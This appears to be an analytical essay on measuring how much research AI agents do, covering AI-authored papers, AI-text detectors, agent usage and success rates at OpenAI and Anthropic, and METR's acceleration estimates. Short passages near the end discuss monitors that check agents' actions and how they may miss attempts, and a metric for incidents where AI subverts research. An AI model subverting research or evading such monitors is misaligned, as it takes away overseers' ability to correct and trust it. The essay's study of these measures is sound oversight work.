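Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed each one, a human expert read the 79 with the best average scores, and the organisers accepted 48. GPT-5 scored the papers much lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, with an average of 2.30 against 4.23 on a scale of 1 to 6.

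Human authors had to state how much AI contributed to each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. In 23.3% of submissions, they credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage. Among accepted papers the share was 14.9%, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more.

The evidence for that is weak. Judging by the percentages, about 7 of 59 fully AI-driven papers were accepted (12%), compared with 41 of the other 194 (21%). A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Papers whose authors credited AI with most of the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances. Authors also had a reason to exaggerate AI's part, since the conference existed to showcase it.

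Humans were more involved in the early stages than in analysis and writing. They didn't reliably check the bibliography, as an automated check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 papers.

### Disclosures, surveys and detectors

AI's share of all papers is hard to count because authors rarely report using it. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI, even though 70% of journals required disclosure. By contrast, *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum) cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers said they used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024.

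The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a chemist who asks a chatbot to explain a paper uses AI but may have nothing to disclose. Such ordinary use seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, though, so disclosures probably miss most of the use that journals want to know about.

Detection from wording doesn't depend on authors' honesty, but detectors make mistakes in both directions. They flag some human-written papers (the false positive rate) and catch only some AI-written ones (the true positive rate). The share of papers that a detector flags is therefore:

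flagged = share × true positive rate + (1 − share) × false positive rate

Solving for the share of papers that AI wrote gives:

share = (flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of papers, with a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 85%. The estimated share of AI-written papers is (20 − 10) / (85 − 10), or about 13%. Out of 1,000 papers, AI wrote about 133, and the detector flags 113 of those along with 87 that people wrote. The corrected estimate for the whole group can be accurate even though people wrote more than two in five of the flagged papers.

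The correction also depends on knowing the detector's error rates, and when the detector is weak, a small mistake in those rates can change the estimate a lot. An early OpenAI detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If it flagged 12% of a journal's papers, the estimated share of AI-written papers would be 18%. If its false positive rate on that journal were really 11%, the estimate would be 7%.

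*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* covers one track of the conference, for papers that argue for a view. In it, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review for breaking its policy on AI use. It asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123 (12.7%). The organisers ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives, but if people wrote four-fifths of the papers, even a 1% false positive rate would mean about eight wrongful rejections.

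These percentages can't be extended to research in general, because a position paper consists mostly of argument and a chatbot can produce a whole one without running an experiment. ICLR used detectors more cautiously for its 2026 conference. The detectors only flagged papers for people to check, and extensive use of AI was grounds for rejection if it wasn't disclosed.

### Which sections give AI away

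Detectors also work better on some parts of a paper than on others. *SciContrib-Bench* compares 1,632 matched passages by people and AI, based on 300 papers in three fields. A simple statistical model using 16 features of style was right 84.5% of the time overall. It did best on passages that interpret results (93.5%) and worst on abstracts (74.5%).

These figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of AI text caught and the share of human text correctly cleared. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy also determines the bottom half of the correction formula:

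true positive rate − false positive rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The smaller this difference, the more an error in the flagged share distorts the estimate.

| Text tested | Balanced accuracy | Difference between the rates | Effect of a one-point error in the flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 93.5% | 0.87 | 1.1 points |
| Abstracts | 74.5% | 0.49 | 2.0 points |
| Paraphrased text (a different detector) | 51.8% | 0.036 | 28 points |

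Abstracts are the most convenient text to count because they are usually free to read even when the paper isn't, but this detector is least reliable on them.

The last row is for a fine-tuned language model that made no errors on text like its training data. Translating the passages into another language and back reduced its accuracy almost to that of guessing. Although the model still ranked AI passages above human ones 98.9% of the time, its cut-off between "human" and "AI" was in the wrong place. Someone with labelled examples could move the cut-off, but for a real journal, nobody knows which authors have paraphrased their text, or how.

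The order of the sections also depends on the detector. Detectors based on how predictable the text is found the opposite pattern. If a survey of journals found more AI-written text in discussion sections than in abstracts, the difference could come from how authors write or from the choice of detector.

### AI prose, AI as a subject, and research by agents

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the most widely quoted count of AI in science, which covers papers that mention AI as a subject or a method. It counts about 80,150 such publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from 63,547 the year before. They made up 6.8% of all natural-science papers, with shares ranging from 5.8% in the physical sciences to 8.8% in earth science. In 2010, all these shares were below 1%.

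| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of papers since 2023 | Authors who disclosed using AI |
| 6.8% of natural-science papers in 2025 | Papers that mention AI |
| 18.4% of one NeurIPS track in 2026 | Papers rejected for breaking the rules on AI use |
| 58% of researchers in 2025 | People who use AI tools for some part of their work |

A climate scientist who trains a neural network to predict rainfall, and writes all the code and text by hand, adds one paper to the AI Index's count. Stanford HAI notes that scientists have used machine learning this way for decades. A botanist who does months of fieldwork and has a chatbot polish the English may trigger a detector. If the three researchers who tested the data filter wrote up the project themselves, a detector should find nothing, even though agents wrote 90% of the code and ran the experiments. The AI Index wouldn't count that paper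 either, because machine learning isn't a natural science.

None of the four figures measures how much research AI agents do, and combining them wouldn't give an estimate. Growth in one is only weak evidence of growth in another. For example, AI-related publications could rise by 26% because more scientists used standard prediction software, with no agents involved.

### What would make authors keep an honest record?

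Under some proposals, authors would give more detail about how they used AI. Bianchi and colleagues want journals to adopt a stage-by-stage checklist like the one at Agents4Science. The Agents4Science *Paper Submissions* list shows authors' answers alongside automated audits of their code. Mo proposes standard categories for AI's contributions, such as suggesting a hypothesis or analysing data, and a named person responsible for checking each contribution. Papers would also give the exact model, its instructions and its settings.

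In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu and colleagues suggest a method that would rely less on authors' honesty. Reviewers would grade a paper by whether the best AI system of the time could have produced it alone, only with human direction, or not at all. To decide, they would compare it with fully disclosed AI papers published for this purpose. The grade could help a hiring committee decide how much credit to give, but it wouldn't measure AI's participation. If a researcher spent a year producing by hand something that an agent could have done overnight, the paper would get the lowest grade even though AI had no part in it.

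Machine-readable logs come closer to recording what happened. Yin and colleagues want the log to include every pause, approval and change of plan by a person, along with discarded results and drafts. An outsider could then see whether the agent found the right experiment itself or followed a scientist's correction. Mo wants research tools to create such records automatically, because nobody can reconstruct an agent's thousands of decisions afterwards. Software for tracking experiments already records some of this information, but Mo writes that no major journal requires such records. The records also cost money to store and can expose private data.

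Authors currently have little reason to disclose AI's part in their work. Lu and colleagues argue that disclosure brings stigma and uncertain liability but no reward. Suppose disclosure lowers a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 20%. An author who hides AI's part keeps the 25% chance unless the journal finds out and rejects the paper. An author who cares only about acceptance therefore does better by hiding it if the risk of discovery is below 20%. A ban on future submissions would lower that threshold, and so would a separate track where disclosed AI work faced no penalty.

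Rules alone don't seem to stop reviewers from using AI when it is prohibited. The machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke its 2026 rules on AI use, and it found hundreds. It rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of those rules, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

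Shah has tried a simpler check, asking authors about their papers. In August 2026, as an editor of the journal TMLR, Shah took ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review and contacted their authors. 机器之心 reports that authors from seven submissions came to a meeting, and that those from three couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. These papers already looked weak, so the result can't be generalized to all submissions. An interview also tests understanding rather than who did the work, and a careful author could study an agent's paper well enough to pass.

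Shah also wants journals to audit logs and code. Random audits could make false statements risky without anyone reading every log, but an author could still run an agent outside the logging software and copy in its ideas. Agents4Science shows that authors can also have an incentive to overstate AI's part, and a company selling a research agent has a similar reason to leave out human help. Auditors would need to look for unreported human work as well as unreported AI use.

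## How much of the daily research work at AI companies do agents do?

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to the company's own index. Researchers at OpenAI delegate tasks to agents, and in October the agents finished, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two percentages measure different things, and both companies say people still choose what to work on.

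AI companies can measure agents' work in more detail than other research organisations can. Nearly all of an AI company's experiments are computer programs, and its agents run on systems it controls, so it can have another model read the logs and classify the agents' work. A chemistry department has no such record, because much of its work happens at a bench.

Agents probably do a much smaller share of the work in most other sciences, because researchers at AI companies get new models before the public does, have far more computing power than most scientists, and don't have to wait for cells to grow. The companies also sell these agents, and OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, a post about what customers gain by spending more on AI, repeats the main figure from the company's research on its own staff.

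### Three agent-workdays for every workday

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than humans' total working time. By October, researchers used an average of 5.7 agent-workdays each per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at their typical daily peak.

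An agent that runs around the clock adds three agent-workdays every day, so running one agent per researcher nonstop would produce a ratio of about 3. Tunguz, an investor, compares the arrangement to paying for a second and third shift. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that running time doesn't measure discoveries or productivity. For example, an agent that spends nine hours on a bug it introduced adds more to the total than one that fixes the bug in ten minutes.

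In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure. The top tenth of users therefore consumed more than twice as much as the bottom half, so the average of 3.1 agent-workdays probably describes few individuals well. By October the median had reached $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day.

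Median spending grew about fourfold in two months, while average running time nearly doubled. The growth rates could differ because one is for a median and the other for an average. A switch to a more expensive model would also raise spending without any extra research.

Token counts measure contribution even less well. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, but it's very unlikely that OpenAI's lawyers did 13 times as much legal work.

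OpenAI also sorted its researchers' tokens by Epoch AI's phases of research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the tokens.

Planning's small share of agents' output fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weak evidence because decisions take few words. "Drop the data filter and try a larger model" is one sentence, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of tokens. Even if agents made half of a laboratory's decisions, planning would still be a tiny share of their output.

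### Tasks that agents finish without help

Success rates come closer to measuring contribution because they count finished work. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at what the researcher asked. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them.

| Estimated human time | Finished without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
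| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September report also counted tasks that agents finished with help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes these tasks is therefore more than twice the unassisted rate. Counting interventions is also a crude measure, because correcting a file name counts the same as supplying the idea that solves the problem.

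Agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an October success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

A change in the mix of tasks can therefore raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of task, and the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57%. OpenAI's task mix did change between March and October, and The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the gains. Better models surely account for some of the gains, given how much newer models have improved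 on fixed tests. Recalculating October's overall rate with March's mix of tasks would show how much of the gain remains when the mix is held constant.

The success rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The share of all the work that agents finish alone is roughly:

share finished alone = share of work delegated × unassisted success rate

The share of research work that agents finish depends on both how much researchers delegate and how often agents succeed. With a success rate of 46%, agents would finish about 5% of the work if researchers delegated a tenth of it, and 37% if they delegated four fifths.

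### The automated "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and in its September report it said it had succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

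Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and then graded itself. The definition also doesn't set a minimum success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in ten might qualify. The success rates OpenAI highlights stop at eight-hour tasks, or one day's work, so they are weak evidence about tasks that take several days.

The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI's definition is modest. It allows any amount of human direction, and in METR's early results from MirrorCode, agents finished well-specified coding tasks that would take a person weeks. But the definition doesn't require an agent to notice when a task is misconceived, as a good human intern would. The agents that failed at open-ended projects were weakest at this kind of judgement, so an agent could meet the definition and still write papers like theirs.

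### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before the release of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google. Neither figure is specific to research, and the two companies may attribute lines of code to AI differently.

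The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The eightfold increase also suggests that Claude's share of the code is well above 80%. If Claude wrote exactly 80%, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much code as engineers merged in 2024, even though engineers now mostly direct and review. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the code not credited to Claude includes automatically generated lines. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

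A more accurate count of lines of code would still not measure research. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but they raised Claude's share of the code without replacing any work people had been doing.

### Claude's share of the tasks

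In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled records from July, including internal messages, and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

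The index weights tasks by human working time. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (level 4) means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

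The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how abruptly the work changed. Suppose the three researchers with the data filter spend half their time on coding, with agents at level 3, and half on everything else, with agents at level 2. At those levels, Claude leads none of the work. If a slightly better model moves coding to level 4, the share that Claude leads rises to 50%, even though agents were already writing most of the code. Publishing the share of work at each level every month would show whether something similar happened at Anthropic.

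Another weakness is that Claude does the rating. Ding and colleagues found that even people often disagree about such ratings. Anthropic could have staff rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, which would at least show whether Claude tends to rate more generously than they do.

A Claude model also judged the success of Claude Code sessions at Anthropic. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. *RSI Is the New AGI* reads these approximate rates from Anthropic's chart:

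| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

Claude's 76% on open-ended tasks cannot be meaningfully compared with the 35% for OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how clearly the user specified them, OpenAI sorts them by length, and the two companies use different judges. "Open-ended" here also means something narrower than in the tests of whole research projects. In Anthropic's example, an engineer asked Claude to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The cause was unknown, but it was clear what would count as a solution. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

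Anthropic tested how well models choose a research direction, using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for a next step. A Claude model that was also shown how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, and the older Opus 4.5's suggestion above it 51% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

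A single model with both of these win rates would match researchers overall only if about two thirds of the researchers' choices were detours. So the result doesn't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. Claude might still give a useful second opinion to a researcher who suspects a session has gone wrong.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research, because no single metric tracks automation perfectly. In a companion post, they sort the metrics into four groups: experimental metrics from controlled tests, surveys of staff, operational metrics from daily work, and organisational metrics about the company's structure. The table gives two examples from each group.

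| Group | Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on tests of AI research tasks | Work that agents may soon be able to do | Scores can rise before anyone changes how they work |
| Experimental | Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Whether AI helps safety research as much as other research | Test tasks may be tidier than real ones |
| Survey | Staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Differences between teams | People are poor judges of time saved |
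| Survey | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences the direction of research | Staff may disagree about what counts as high-stakes |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Tasks that people no longer do | People may have dropped a task without an agent taking it over |
| Operational | Incidents in which AI subverts the research process | Whether oversight is keeping up | A low count may mean poor detection |
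| Organisational | Number of researchers | Whether AI replaces staff | A company may hire more people because AI makes each one more valuable |
| Organisational | Capital's share of research spending | A shift from labour to computing | Buying chips for a larger training run raises it too |

Some metrics are more informative together. Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-generated work. They think companies could most easily start tracking oversight with time allocation, high-stakes decisions and lists of what AI has permission to do. Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked would take the most effort. They suggest that companies share some of the more sensitive metrics only with governments or auditors.

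In something close to a retrospective study, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website if it had reviewed every code change. The estimate covers only bugs that caused a known incident, so it can't show how many others both people and Claude would miss.

Its September figures also cover oversight. A monitor that checks agents' actions before they happen blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. The low blocking rate may mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor misses some of their attempts. People can inspect only a tiny part of what the agents do, so they may not know about many of the small decisions in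 research they nominally direct.

### Closer to the actual contribution

Changes in researchers' behaviour are harder to inflate than token counts. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Agents seem to have taken over help that people used to give one another, although more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions.

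Records of researchers' time would test this across all kinds of work. If the researchers with the data filter used to spend 15 hours a week on debugging and now spent three, while running as many experiments as before, agents would probably have taken over most of the debugging. The records would also show where the other 12 hours went. If the researchers spent ten of them checking the agents' code, the agents would have saved them only two hours of work a week. OpenAI's November report included a section on how researchers allocate their time.

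None of this shows who had the ideas, so OpenAI also interviewed its researchers for the November report. The researchers credited people with the ideas in the sample for GPT-6 Astra. They said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

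Asking researchers where an idea came from comes closest to measuring what most people mean by contributing to research. But memory is unreliable, and "helped generate" could describe anything from a decisive suggestion to a useful chart. Researchers would leave much better evidence if they noted the source of each idea when it first came up, including the ideas that later failed.

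## Does the agents' work make research go faster?

Agents' work probably makes research go faster at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they cover only one company, whose research happens almost entirely on computers.

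### Why faster tasks need not mean faster research

Agents speed up some parts of a project and leave others as slow as before. If they make a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes S times as fast:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Without agents, human work would have taken six of the data-filter project's ten weeks, so f is 0.6. Agents halved that time, which made the project about 1.4 times as fast. If they had made the human work ten times as fast, S would be 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Training runs would then take 87% of the project's time, so speeding up the human work further would gain little.

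| Share of the time sped up (f) | S if that work is 2 times as fast | S if 10 times as fast | S if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

The top row applies to a biology project in which cells and instruments take up 70% of the time. Even instant analysis and writing would shorten such a project by less than a third.

Checking also lowers s. Suppose an agent does a ten-hour task in one hour, but a researcher then needs three hours to check it. The task is done 2.5 times as fast, not ten times. If all the human work in the data-filter project sped up by that much, the project would be about 1.6 times as fast. Work that someone could do while waiting for a training run doesn't count towards f, because finishing it sooner doesn't end the project sooner.

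### When researchers change what they do

The formula assumes that people do the same project with and without agents. But researchers who can get code with almost no effort write more of it and try things they would have skipped. Kwa (2026) used this change in behavior to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, starting from the company's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as before. The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.

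Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If each finding needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding could at most double the number of findings, and so at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers now use more code for each hour of other work. Kwa's simplest model allows for this:

research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times the code and no change in the other work, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

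The answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the simple model. These three cases all produce eight times as much code:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
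| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move on to other tasks as coding gets quicker, so only a very large speed-up could have produced so much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more hours coding, and a smaller speed-up could have produced the same amount.

The calculation is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise in comparable code and reduces the researcher speed-up to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, suggests that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly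 2.5 times as much useful code and a speed-up of 1.6.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. This is a good answer to the objection about wordiness, but it doesn't show how valuable the extra code is. Some of it is for products, not research, and people may write code because it has become easy or fun. The measure also gives code in the 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April the same weight as code behind a new training method. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times for coding agents alone, which seems reasonable as a guess but too high to treat as a minimum.

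Research needs experiments as well as researchers, so even a correct figure for researchers isn't the speed-up of research. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires making researchers 3.5 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect was still well short of doubling the company's overall progress. Unlike the first formula, Greenblatt's has no ceiling, because it assumes that better-chosen experiments can always make up for a shortage of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled without being held back by a shortage of computing power, but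 considers it plausible that a shortage will hold it back later.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. AI slowed them down by about 20% on average, but they thought it had sped them up by about 20%.

That result applies to older models. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models appear to speed developers up meaningfully. But the trial had become hard to run, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they were withholding some tasks from the trial for this reason.

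Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI makes the developer 1.33 times as fast overall, but if they submit only the five tasks it doesn't speed up, because those are the ones they don't mind doing by hand, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound. That seems right for time saved on the tasks people do, but it's less clear for the value of their work, since a task that nobody would do without AI may not be worth much.

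The developers in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported doubling would be an actual speed-up by a factor of about 1.3. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error, because inexperience with AI explains part of the 2025 result and Anthropic's staff use Claude constantly. But the trial shows that skilled people can confidently report a speed-up when AI slowed them down.

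Staff surveys also disagree widely. In July 2026, METR cited self-reported gains of around four times from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and around two times from a METR survey. It noted that both sources carry strong warnings about relying on these figures. By October, informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack included estimates as high as 12 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave these little weight because staff had answered without much thought.

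In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, was poorly framed and offered answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but not because of the survey. Asking the same people one well-designed question every month would be more useful, because a steady bias would distort the level of the answers but not the trend.

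### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* relies mainly on Anthropic's own records. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed staff about 15 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the published argument depends largely on one capability index.

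That index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's index combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and choosing the values that best fit the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics contributes more to the top end of Epoch's.

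Points on the scale depend on this formula, so models that gain them twice as fast aren't necessarily getting better at research twice as fast. The tasks also have checkable answers, and models now score near the maximum on more and more of them. A few hard benchmarks therefore increasingly influence the newest models' values.

METR compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth before then. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) estimates the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

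| Data or method | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval assumes that METR's main analysis is the right one, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects the uncertainty. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence, and one figure from Anthropic's private risk report is consistent with that judgement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from that figure.

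The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees a case from public models alone for a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models rule that out, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay redrew the graph, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well. This matters for forecasts because a jump from one unusually large model might not happen again, while a steeper trend could continue.

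### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's role. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research. On the simplest reading, if the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed without AI would now be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The table shows how that figure depends on both of METR's estimates.

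| Total acceleration | AI's effect if its share is 80% | AI's effect if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

To double the pace of a whole company, AI would have to speed up its researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's result and estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from both larger training runs and better algorithms, so if training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings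 Cotra's rough figure for today to ten times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the figure of 12 times from the Slack polls, but those polls are weak support. Kwa's estimate for the spring was 2.5 times. Agents may have improved a great deal by October, and they help with more than coding, so both figures could be right. The gap could also mean that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so a tenfold gain would have to come mostly from agents working under people's direction.

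Computing power is the first rival explanation. METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers suddenly get more done, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that accounting for this extra computing power lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. If agents double the effective labour and the company also raises computing power for experiments to twice its earlier trend, progress doubles under Greenblatt's formula, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46.

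Whether AI should get credit for the extra computing power depends on the comparison. Anthropic might not have bought it if agents had never existed, but the company would still have the chips if the agents disappeared tomorrow. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure might both be reasonable answers to different questions, though Tadepalli's depends on how far Anthropic acted on the incentive.

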